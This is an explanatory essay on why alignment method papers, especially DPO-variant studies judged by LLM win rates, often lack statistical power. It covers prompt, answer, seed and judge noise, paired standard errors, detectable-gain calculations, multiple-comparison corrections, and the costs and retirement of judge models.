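# How Evaluation Costs Limit Statistical Power in Alignment Method Papers

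## How alignment papers test a method, and what can vary by chance

Alignment, in the narrow sense common in machine learning, means getting a language model to follow instructions, human preferences and safety rules. An alignment method paper proposes a new way of training a model to do this, or compares existing ways. The evidence is usually a test score a few points above that of an established method. Whether a few points mean anything depends on the study's statistical power, which is the probability that it detects an improvement of a given size when the improvement exists. Increasing power costs money because a paid model or a person must judge every extra test answer, and every extra training run occupies expensive processors for hours. Cost is therefore an obvious possible explanation when studies are too small, though habit and publishing incentives could have much the same effect.

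### An invented paper

Suppose a university team starts with a language model that has seven billion parameters (a "7B" model) and has already learned to predict text in pre-training. All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good answers. The next stage is preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled.

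The standard method for this last stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Previously, researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO skips the reward model. For each pair of answers, it measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the model's starting point, subtracts the same quantity for the other answer, and adjusts the model to widen the difference. A coefficient, β, controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Researchers have since varied nearly every part of this method. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 versions, including the original.

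The invented team proposes another DPO variant. It trains one model with plain DPO and one with the new variant, on the same data, and then has to find out which gives better answers. Open-ended prompts have no answer key. Human raters could compare the answers, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". They studied a substitute, the LLM judge, which is a strong language model that reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Their best judge, GPT-4, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

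The team has its judge compare each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model on 500 prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer. Plain DPO wins 200 times and the variant 210 times, so the paper's main result is a gain from 40% to 42%, a difference of ten prompts. The team adds an ablation table, in which each row shows the result of retraining with one part of the method removed or changed. Without the new weighting term the variant wins 205 times, and the team concludes from this difference of five prompts that the term contributes one point.

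Real papers look much like this, often with larger gains. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant of DPO that adjusts β continuously during training. The paper tests it on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as judge (*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, 2025). With an 8B Llama model, the win rate was 17.7% under DPO and 21.1% under the variant. In one ablation, three fixed schedules for β replaced the adaptive rule and gave win rates between 18.1% and 18.5%.

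### What would change if the team did it again

Imagine that the team repeats its study and changes one thing at a time.

First it keeps both trained models and draws 500 fresh prompts from the same source. Some prompts suit one model better than the other, so the scores change. This variation is called prompt noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the first model's score would typically shift by about five questions on another set of 100, so a lead of two is little evidence that the second model is better.

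Next the team keeps the same models and prompts but generates the answers again. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt yields a different answer, and sometimes a different verdict. This is answer noise, and averaging over several answers per prompt reduces it. Its size relative to prompt noise seems to depend on the test. Wang compared models question by question on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and found that answer noise is typically larger than prompt noise. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for judged conversation. On the 80 questions of MT-Bench, differences between prompts contributed several times as much variance as repeated answers, and for two of the five models repeated answers contributed almost none. Part of this contrast probably comes from method, because Wang compared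 models in pairs, which cancels much of the difficulty that a prompt poses to both, while Zhu and colleagues measured each model alone. The judged conversations in *CyclicJudge* are closer to an alignment paper's test, but Wang's paired comparisons are closer to its question of whether one model is better than another.

The first two repetitions reuse the same trained models. For the third, the team trains both models again with the same data and settings but a new training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. Each new checkpoint (one saved copy of a trained model) will be a little better or worse than the last, and this variation is called seed noise. Li trained plain DPO with five seeds on a 1.5B model and got an average of 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, though the test was school mathematics, not alignment. In a separate set of three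 runs at the same model size, the standard deviation was only 0.6 points. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes another DPO variant, reports 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. Seed noise can therefore hide a gain of 2 points or hardly matter, and a single run can't show which. Even several runs can mislead. Li's first results were identical across seeds because a software fault kept the seed from reaching the component that shuffles the data.

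Judging more prompts does not reduce seed noise. Prompt noise shrinks in a large test because lucky and unlucky prompts offset each other, but a seed that happens to produce a slightly better model raises its score across many prompts at once, and nothing in the test offsets that. With 50,000 prompts, the team would know almost exactly how good these two checkpoints are, but not how good the next two will be. If checkpoints from one recipe typically vary by 1 point around their average, the gap between one DPO checkpoint and one checkpoint of the variant varies by about 1.4 points, however long the test is. Only more training runs reduce this variation. Wang counts training seeds as a form of answer noise, but notes that a training seed, unlike the random choices behind a single answer, does not act on each question independently. For that reason, the two should be kept separate. Seed noise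 also affects the ablation table, since every row is a new training run.

Judge error is the remaining source of variation. Part of it is random, and using more prompts averages that part out. *SGDPO* (2025) sent identical answers to the judge repeatedly and found that the verdicts were fairly stable on MT-Bench but notably less stable on AlpacaEval 2. The rest is bias, which stays the same however often the evaluation is repeated. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, and its inconsistent verdicts usually favoured the answer shown first. Shuffling the order corrects for this, but a preference for long answers is harder to remove because a training method may well change how long a model's answers are.

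A judge's bias cancels when the team subtracts one win rate from the other only if it favours both models equally, and often it does not. Zhu and colleagues had five models judge one another's answers on MT-Bench, and three different models came first depending on the judge. In safety testing, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared two common judges on more than five million answers. The judges' estimates of attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model under attack fulfils, in the judge's view) differed by up to 24% depending on the model, although the models all descended from the same 7B original. Qu and colleagues used Arena-Hard, another set of judged prompts, to test published checkpoints from an earlier study of DPO variants. They used a newer judge because the provider had retired the original one. Every preference-optimized model scored below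 the fine-tuned model it started from, the reverse of the pattern on AlpacaEval 2. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so the change of judge may not explain the whole reversal. Still, adding more prompts under either judge alone, however many, would not have exposed the disagreement.

### Standard error, significance and power

Statisticians measure chance variation with the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. Suppose the invented team's gain of 2 points has a standard error of 2 points, which is realistic for a few hundred prompts. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of many repetitions. It extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from roughly −2 to +6 points, so the variant may be worse than DPO or much better than the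 team believes.

A difference between two methods is significant at the 5% level if equally good methods would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. The team's 2-point gap is far from significant, because equally good methods would produce a gap of 2 points or more, in either direction, about 32% of the time.

A standard error covers only the variation that went into its calculation. The usual one is calculated from the spread of verdicts across prompts. With one answer per prompt, it includes prompt noise, answer noise and the random part of judge error, but not seed noise or judge bias. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports standard errors of this kind. AlpacaEval's own software gave 1.3 points for a DPO-trained Llama model with a win rate of 16.8%. Compared with that figure, the 3.4-point difference between DPO and the full method of Qu and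 colleagues seems too large to come from the chance choice of prompts alone, while the differences of 0.4 to 0.8 points between DPO and the fixed schedules are too small to support a conclusion. This comparison is rough, because the standard error is for a single win rate and a prompt-by-prompt comparison of two models can be more precise. The 95% intervals that Qu and colleagues draw for a second benchmark also come from prompt-level verdicts, so they describe particular checkpoints rather than the training recipe.

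Unlike significance, power is a property of a study's design, so it can be calculated before anyone collects data. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two chat systems, where 65% of all people prefer the second. A study with 100 raters has more than an 80% chance of finding a significant preference, which meets the customary minimum of 80%. With 25 raters, the chance is about 30%. The paper's survey of language-processing research, which predates the current wave of alignment methods, suggests that low power is an old problem. On one popular test set, the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points, but a study could reliably detect only improvements of about 1.6 points or more.

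### How weak studies miss gains and exaggerate them

The obvious harm of low power is that real improvements go unnoticed. A team tries a good idea, sees nothing convincing, and drops it.

Low power also means that the results that reach significance overstate the true effect on average. Suppose the invented variant is 2 points better than DPO, and 1,000 teams run the same study, each with a standard error of 2 points. To reach significance, a team must observe a difference of at least 3.9 points (1.96 standard errors). A team that measures the true gain exactly therefore gets a non-significant result, and only teams that overestimate it can report a significant improvement. About 170 of the 1,000 teams reach significance, so the power is 17%. One or two of these wrongly find the variant significantly worse. Among all 170, the average difference, ignoring sign, is 5 points, two and a half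 times the true gain.

These figures follow from formulas in van Zwet and Cator (2020), *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, which proves that the exaggeration grows as power falls. Confidence intervals don't correct for this, since only about 84% of the 170 significant studies have a 95% interval that contains the true gain of 2 points. If each team had tested enough to reduce its standard error to 0.7 points, power would be about 81% and the average significant gain would be 2.2 points, close to the true gain.

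This happens even without a significance test. Van Zwet and Cator's proof covers any cut-off, including scoring higher than the baseline. Suppose teams test a variant that is exactly as good as DPO, with the same standard error of 2 points, and write a paper whenever the variant comes out ahead. Half of them will write one, and their average reported gain will be 1.6 points, close to the 2 points in the invented paper.

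The exaggeration depends only on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error, so the same calculation applies in any field, but typical power differs between fields. For a large collection of medical trials, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts median power at 13%, at which a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. These figures can't be assumed to hold for alignment papers. Their power depends on how many prompts and seeds they use and on the size of the true gains, which low-powered studies fail to measure reliably.

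We need evidence on three questions. Does the cost of judging and training keep studies small, or would they be small anyway? Does cost also determine which comparisons teams make, so that they seldom run, for example, a second seed for every row of an ablation table? And are the gains that alignment papers report larger than prompt noise, answer noise, seed noise and judge error would produce on their own?

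## Calculation: the smallest gain a test set can detect

A test set with more prompts costs more to run and can detect smaller improvements. A short calculation gives the smallest improvement a team can expect to detect. Most of the uncertainty in that calculation comes from one input, the correlation between two models' results on the same prompts.

### The standard error of one score

Take one model and a test on which every prompt ends in a win (1) or a loss (0). Suppose the model would win on a share p of all possible prompts. The result on a randomly drawn prompt lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent prompts divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

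standard error of one score = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a win rate of 40% on 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.24/500), or 2.2 points. It is highest at a win rate of 50% and falls slowly on either side, to 1.8 points at 20%. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

The formula closely matches published standard errors. The documentation of *AlpacaEval* lists win rates for the first version of the test, which has 805 prompts, with standard errors calculated from the individual verdicts. For a model with a win rate of 41.2%, both the published standard error and the formula's result are 1.7 points. For all eight models listed, not counting the reference model, the formula is within 0.1 points of the published value. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that in version 2 the judge gives a probability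 that the model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Scores between 0 and 1 can't vary more than yes/no scores with the same average, so for version 2 the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error.

### The difference between two scores

An alignment paper that compares two methods needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. If the invented team had tested DPO on one set of 500 prompts and its variant on another, the two errors would be independent, so their variances would add. The difference between 40% and 42% would then have a standard error of √(0.24/500 + 0.2436/500), or about 3.1 percentage points.

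In fact both models answer the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting the scores prompt by prompt:

variance of A − B = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

When both models have a win rate near p, the variance of the per-prompt difference between their results is about 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between those results. A higher correlation therefore reduces the noise in the difference.

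For yes/no scores, we can see the same thing by counting. Suppose that of the 500 prompts, both models win on 155, both lose on 245, only the variant wins on 55, and only DPO wins on 45. The 400 prompts on which they agree add nothing to the gap. If the methods were equally good, each of the 100 disagreements would go either way like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √100 = 10 prompts. The variant's lead is also 10 prompts, and 10 prompts out of 500 is 2 points, so the gain of 2 points has a standard error of 2 points, as assumed for the invented paper earlier. Without pairing, the standard error would have been 3.1 points.

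Pairing costs nothing extra here, because the team has already paid for both sets of verdicts and only has to record them by prompt. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation, because readers can't calculate all three from the two win rates alone.

### Why 80% power takes 2.8 standard errors

Significance at the 5% level takes an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. Suppose the true gain is exactly that large. Half of all studies will then observe less than the true gain and miss the threshold, so power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true gain has to lie far enough above the threshold that only a fifth of studies fall short. In a normal distribution, a fifth of the values lie more than 0.84 standard deviations below the average. The true gain must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

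smallest detectable gain = 2.8 × √(variance of A − B, divided by n)

Solving for n, the number of prompts needed to detect a chosen gain, gives 7.85 times the variance, divided by the square of the gain. Miller's version of the formula splits the variance into a prompt part and an answer part, and divides the answer part by the number of answers per prompt. In one worked example, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from about 13 points to about 7.5. In another, detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 questions if the scores contain no answer noise, so a judged test with one answer per prompt would need more. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

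Standard software makes it easy to calculate only about half the number of questions a paired comparison needs. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated that telling 65% from 60% takes 1,028 questions when the correlation ρ is 0.3. Three of five common formulas and tools return the number for an unpaired comparison in a form that already leaves out a factor of two, so a user who multiplies that output by 1 − ρ to account for pairing gets 515. Kotawala doesn't claim that published studies have made this mistake.

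### Measured noise on real tests

To use the formula before running a test, a team needs a realistic value for the variance of A − B. Wang measured it for more than 100,000 pairs of models. The study starts from a standard identity:

total variance = prompt variance + answer variance

These are prompt noise and answer noise, expressed as variances. For one model with yes/no scores, the two always add up to p(1 − p), so reducing one can increase the other. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a prompt variance of 1/12 and an answer variance of 1/6, for a total of 1/4. If the team makes the model always give its most probable answer, answer variance disappears, but prompt variance triples to 1/4. Wang saw much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prompt noise was larger when the models' answers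 had little randomness, and answer noise was larger when they had more, but the total stayed about the same. Making a model deterministic therefore doesn't make a test more precise, but averaging several answers per prompt does.

Wang's all-pairs method takes every pair of models for which question-by-question results exist and calculates the variance of their paired difference. Pairs whose gap exceeds five standard errors are left off the plots, since nobody doubts which model is better. On most tests the remaining pairs lie close to a single curve, which gives a rule of thumb:

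variance of A − B ≈ p(1 − p)

The standard error of a paired difference is then about the same as that of a single score. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 in the earlier formula.

Wang explains the rule by assuming that two models have the same chance of success, u, on any given question. Across questions, u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most questions are either nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Subtracting the scores cancels the difficulty of the questions and leaves only the randomness in each model's answers. Each model contributes an average variance of p(1 − p)/2 per question, for a total of p(1 − p). Under these assumptions, even two copies of one model differ by as much as the rule predicts if each answers every question independently.

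Kotawala's data provide a separate check of the rule. In 40 comparisons among five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests, pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, compared with the predicted factor of 2. The middle half of the comparisons ranged from 1.6 to 2.75, so the rule can be noticeably off for a particular pair. Wang also reports exceptions on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, since their results there are closer to independent. Kotawala found correlations above 0.9 between some neighbouring models at the top of a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a large test of knowledge and reasoning. Correlations that high are possible only if the models' answers hardly vary.

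Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to show how much pairing and averaging help when models solve half of the problems. The last column below, which is not from Wang, gives the gain that a study would detect with 80% power, calculated as 2.8 times the standard error.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Observed difference needed for significance | True gain needed for 80% power |
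|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points | about 15 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points | about 11 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points | about 11 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | about 3–6 points |

Pairing and averaging together reduce the required difference at least threefold with the same 164 problems. Programs are cheap to check by running them, but in a judged test every extra answer needs another paid verdict. Averaging also makes very small differences significant. In one of Wang's examples, a model that is right 61% of the time on every question is significantly better than one that is right 60% of the time, given enough answers, but this doesn't show whether a consistent gain of one point matters.

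### What common test sets can detect

Wang measured the rule only on tests that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and left open whether it extends further. If we assume it also applies to win rates and attack success rates, then with one answer per prompt, the smallest detectable gain near a score of 50% is 1.4/√n, or 140 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

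Two of the test sets in the next table contain harmful requests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) has 313. Two others, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, test helpfulness. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts. The table also includes GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, for comparison because it has an answer key and needs no judge.

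| Test set | Prompts | Smallest detectable gain, scores near 50% | Scores near 20% | Scores near 50%, without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 14 points | 11 points | 20 points |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 8 points | 6 points | 11 points |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 6 points | 5 points | 9 points |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 5 points | 4 points | 7 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4 points | 3 points | 5 points |

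None of these tests can reliably detect a gain of 2 points. With a win rate near 50%, that would take about 4,900 prompts, and a gain of 1 point would take about 19,600. The invented team, with win rates around 40%, would need roughly 4,700 prompts instead of 500 to detect a 2-point gain.

The figures are sensitive to the assumed correlation. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.5, AlpacaEval could detect a gain of about 3 points near 50%. A high correlation is plausible for two checkpoints trained from the same starting model, especially if repeated answers vary as little as Zhu and colleagues found in judged conversation. But judges add random error, which lowers the correlation. Measuring it would require prompt-level verdicts from alignment papers. The table also leaves out seed noise, so the smallest detectable gain between two training methods is larger than it shows.

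The smallest detectable gain is the true gain that a test would detect 80% of the time, so a smaller observed gain can still be significant. Qu and colleagues, for example, reported a gain of 3.4 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. At their win rates, close to 20%, the rule gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. An observed difference must then reach 2.7 points to be significant, and their result does, but it is below the smallest detectable gain of 3.9 points. If the true gain is 3.4 points, about three in ten repetitions on fresh prompts would fail to find a significant difference. The true gain may well be smaller, since selection favours overestimates. In a similar case from Kotawala, two models differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a common-sense reasoning test with 10,042 questions. The difference was just significant (p = 0.049), but reliably detecting a gap that small would take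 about twice as many questions.

### Graded scores and MT-Bench

Several of these tests do not produce simple wins and losses, so the table is only approximate for them. The Arena-Hard judge compares each pair of answers in both orders and rates its preference on a five-point scale, and a statistical model turns the ratings into a win rate. With the StrongREJECT scoring prompt, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, a grader records whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5. For such tests, it is better to calculate the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt and use the variance of those differences in the general formula.

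MT-Bench's judge scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, so the expression p(1 − p) does not apply, and the average score does not show how widely the scores vary. The calculation therefore requires s, the standard deviation of the score differences between two models. The smallest detectable gain is 2.8 × s/√80, or 0.31 × s. For example, if s is 2 points, the test can detect a gain of about 0.6 points. Each question also has a follow-up, which makes 160 scored answers per model, but the two answers in a conversation are related, so the 80 conversations are the safer unit to count.

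Li and colleagues compared how well such tests tell 20 leading models apart. They counted the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, which is stricter than a significance test. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of pairs, Arena-Hard 87.4%, and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 83.2%. Arena-Hard was their own new test, but the choice of measure alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. They also chose difficult prompts for Arena-Hard because easy ones fail to distinguish good models, so test-set size probably explains only part of the gap. The high percentages for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 don't carry over to alignment papers, because the 20 models came from different developers and varied widely in quality, whereas a DPO variant and plain DPO usually differ by a few points.

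### Small samples

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the interval works with few questions. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with known true accuracy, and counted how often the interval contained that accuracy. The nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

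The problem is worst near 0% and 100%, where many safety results lie. If a model resists all 100 attacks in a test, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/100) = 0, and the confidence interval shrinks to a single point, even though other attacks could still succeed.

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every true value p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from p rather than from the observed score. For 0 successes in 100 attacks, it runs from 0% to 3.7%. The Bayesian interval starts with all success rates equally likely and updates on the results, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. In the same example, the central 95% of this distribution runs from almost 0% to 3.6%. Both intervals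 take a few lines of code and no extra data. For paired comparisons on small tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried gave intervals that were too narrow, and they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the two models being compared.

They deliberately give no sample size above which the simple formula is safe. Kotawala's simulations suggest that 500 prompts are usually enough for a paired test. In those simulations, five standard tests had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%, and their median power was between 76% and 79%, compared with the formula's 80%. The simple formula should therefore be adequate for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, except for scores close to 0% or 100%, but the 14-point figure for JailbreakBench is a rougher estimate.

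### Related prompts

The formulas so far assume independent prompts, but many tests use groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may fail all of them, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations for every pair of questions in the same group to the ordinary variance. This correction changes nothing if scores within a group are uncorrelated, and makes each group count as one observation if they are perfectly correlated.

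Miller calculated this correction for Anthropic's models. It raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Several answers to the same prompt also form a group, so a team that counts five answers to each of 500 prompts as 2,500 independent results will overstate its precision.

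The effect is probably small for Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. In the worst case, both prompts in a topic would always give the same result, so the test would have only 250 independent prompts and its smallest detectable gain would rise from 6.3 to 8.9 points. If the correlation within topics were 0.1, the standard error would grow by only 5%.

Larger groups matter more, as Kotawala found by treating the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups. One pair of models differed by 6.6 points, a gap that would take only 432 questions to detect under the ordinary formula. But the gap came mainly from a few subjects, and the correction for grouping raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains. An alignment method that helps mainly with, say, coding prompts would raise the same problem. The correction is needed if the subjects stand for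 a wider range of possible subjects, but not if the team cares only about these 14.

### Many comparisons

A 5% false-positive rate applies to one comparison, but Li's study compared 19 variants with plain DPO. If all 19 were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. With a one-sided test, which looks only for improvements, every false positive makes a variant appear better than DPO. With the usual two-sided test, half of false positives favour DPO on average, so the chance that at least one variant falsely appears better is 1 − 0.975^19, or 38%.

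Such tests are correlated because all the variants are compared with the same DPO checkpoint on the same prompts. If that checkpoint happens to score low, many variants look good at once. False positives therefore tend to come in groups, and the chance of at least one is lower than 62%. The average number is still 19 × 0.05, or about one per study.

Choosing the best of many variants also inflates its score. Suppose a team compares DPO with 19 variants that are equally good, using 500 prompts, and all the scores are near 50%. If Wang's rule holds and each model's remaining noise is independent, the highest-scoring variant will lead DPO by 2.9 points on average, which is more than the 2-point gain in the invented paper.

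The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 19 tests, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/19, or about 0.26%. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it stays at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent.

Correcting for 19 tests reduces power. The threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 3.01 standard errors, and the true gain needed for 80% power rises from 2.80 to 3.85. On a test with 500 prompts, the smallest detectable gain goes from 6.3 to 8.6 points. A study designed for 80% power without the correction has only 42% with it, and restoring the original power takes 1.9 times as many prompts. For 40 tests, Kotawala calculates a factor of 2.11. The first few comparisons therefore add the most to the required sample, and going from 19 tests to 40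 increases it by only about 12%.

Other corrections lose less power. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/19, the next smallest with 0.05/18, and so on until one fails. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. This weaker guarantee may suit a first screening of many variants better than a claim that one particular variant works.

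Software does all of this at no extra cost. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, compares every pair of models it is given and applies either Holm's method or Benjamini–Hochberg to the whole set, so a user can't correct only for the comparisons that look interesting. But the correction must also count every ablation-table row that supports a claim and every variant or setting that the team tried on the same test and dropped before writing the paper. Readers usually can't tell how many variants and settings were dropped.

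## Price records: what judging and repeated runs cost

More prompts, more training seeds and more answers per prompt all make a study more precise, and in the bill they multiply one another:

cost = (prompts × recipes × training seeds × answers per prompt × judgments per answer × price per judgment) + (recipes × training seeds × price per training run)

A recipe here is one row of the results or ablation table, and the number of checkpoints is the number of recipes times the number of seeds. Providers charge for each judgment by the token, which is a word or word fragment. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a DPO variant, calculates the price per judgment from the number of tokens the judge reads and writes, a separate price for each type, and an allowance for failed calls. The paper warns that judging "can dominate the experimental budget".

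Authors can reduce training seeds, answers per prompt and judgments per answer to one each without changing how the results table looks, since each row shows a single score either way. Using fewer prompts or a cheaper judge is easier to notice, because many readers know that AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and papers normally name their judge. Readers notice a missing baseline or ablation row only if they expected one. Teams can also save money by tuning less, since each extra setting they try is another recipe to train and judge. Li gave all 20 DPO versions their published default settings, partly to avoid these extra runs, and stated this openly.

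The *AlpacaEval* software stores each verdict and reuses it when the same pair of answers comes up again. A team that reruns the test on unchanged answers therefore pays nothing and gets an identical score, which could be mistaken for evidence that the judge is perfectly stable.

Some papers say they cut repeats to save money. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer, ran each judge once "to save cost", after early trials in which the judges' average score differed by at most 0.6% over three runs. It also ran each model once, as the older OSWorld test did. The paper guesses that OSWorld's developers settled for one run because a run can cost thousands of dollars per model and because more than 300 independent tasks should leave little variation. The second reason is optimistic, because if answer noise makes up half of the total variance, a score near 50% on 300 tasks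 has a standard deviation of about 2 points from run to run.

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for LLM judges, includes the cost of the evaluation's API calls (paid requests from a program to a provider's models). Reporting this total would help expose hidden cuts, because a reader who knows the price per verdict can estimate how many verdicts the team bought.

### The price of one test run

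A run of AlpacaEval 2 costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, according to its documentation. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the blog post in which the research group LMSYS released Arena-Hard, gives a price of $25 per model, and the later paper by Li and colleagues gives $20. By comparison, AlpacaEval's developers paid crowd workers $300 per 1,000 judgments. At that rate, judging AlpacaEval's 805 prompts costs about $240.

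Arena-Hard has fewer prompts than AlpacaEval but costs more, for two reasons. It judges each pair in both orders, which takes 1,000 verdicts per model at 2.5 cents each. Its judge also writes its own solution before comparing the answers, whereas AlpacaEval 2's judge writes a single token, and written tokens cost more than read ones. GPT-4 Turbo, the original judge of both tests, cost $10 per million tokens read, according to Li and colleagues. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, gives a price of $30 per million tokens written for the vision version of the same release.

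We can use these prices to estimate what the tests would cost with judges on sale in late 2026. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Luna, a much smaller model, for $0.10 and $0.50. Almost all of AlpacaEval's cost is for reading, so its cost changes in proportion to the reading price. Arena-Hard's split between reading and writing is unknown, but its new cost must lie between the estimate that treats all of the old cost as reading and the one that treats it all as writing.

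| Test | Price at release | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, 805 judgments | up to $10 | up to $8 | up to $2 | up to $0.10 |
| Arena-Hard, 1,000 judgments | $25 | $20–33 | $5–8 | $0.25–0.42 |

The table assumes that a new judge reads and writes as many tokens as the old one. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and providers charge for that reasoning as output. If the judge wrote 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict, an AlpacaEval run would cost up to $24 with Astra and $6 with Sol. OpenAI does offer both models at half price in one of its service tiers.

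Actual spending on *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) falls in the same range. The study had four judges from Google and Anthropic score ten models ten times each on three tests, including Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. One judge skipped one test, which leaves 1,100 passes for about $5,000, or roughly $4.50 per pass. Even this study of judge instability did not show the judges both orders of each pair at scale, which would have roughly doubled the cost of the pairwise judging.

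### Retired judges

The original judge models are no longer generally available. OpenAI lists two shutdown dates, March 26 and October 23, 2026, for the GPT-4 Turbo version that judged Arena-Hard at its release, and both have passed. A later GPT-4 Turbo version and the remaining GPT-4 version, which a team might have used for AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench, also shut down on October 23. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, but a university team can hardly count on that.

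Moving to a successor solves the problem only for a while. When OpenAI announced the March shutdown, it recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements. It plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give only two weeks for preview versions, such as Arena-Hard's original judge.

Changing the judge makes older scores unusable as a baseline. LMSYS judged nine models on Arena-Hard with both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The change of judge raised one model's score from 23.1 to 46.6 and lowered another's by 7.3 points. When the same judge scored one model's answers three times, the scores were within 0.3 points of each other. If a team beats a published win rate by 3 points but uses a different judge, the gain is therefore almost no evidence about its method.

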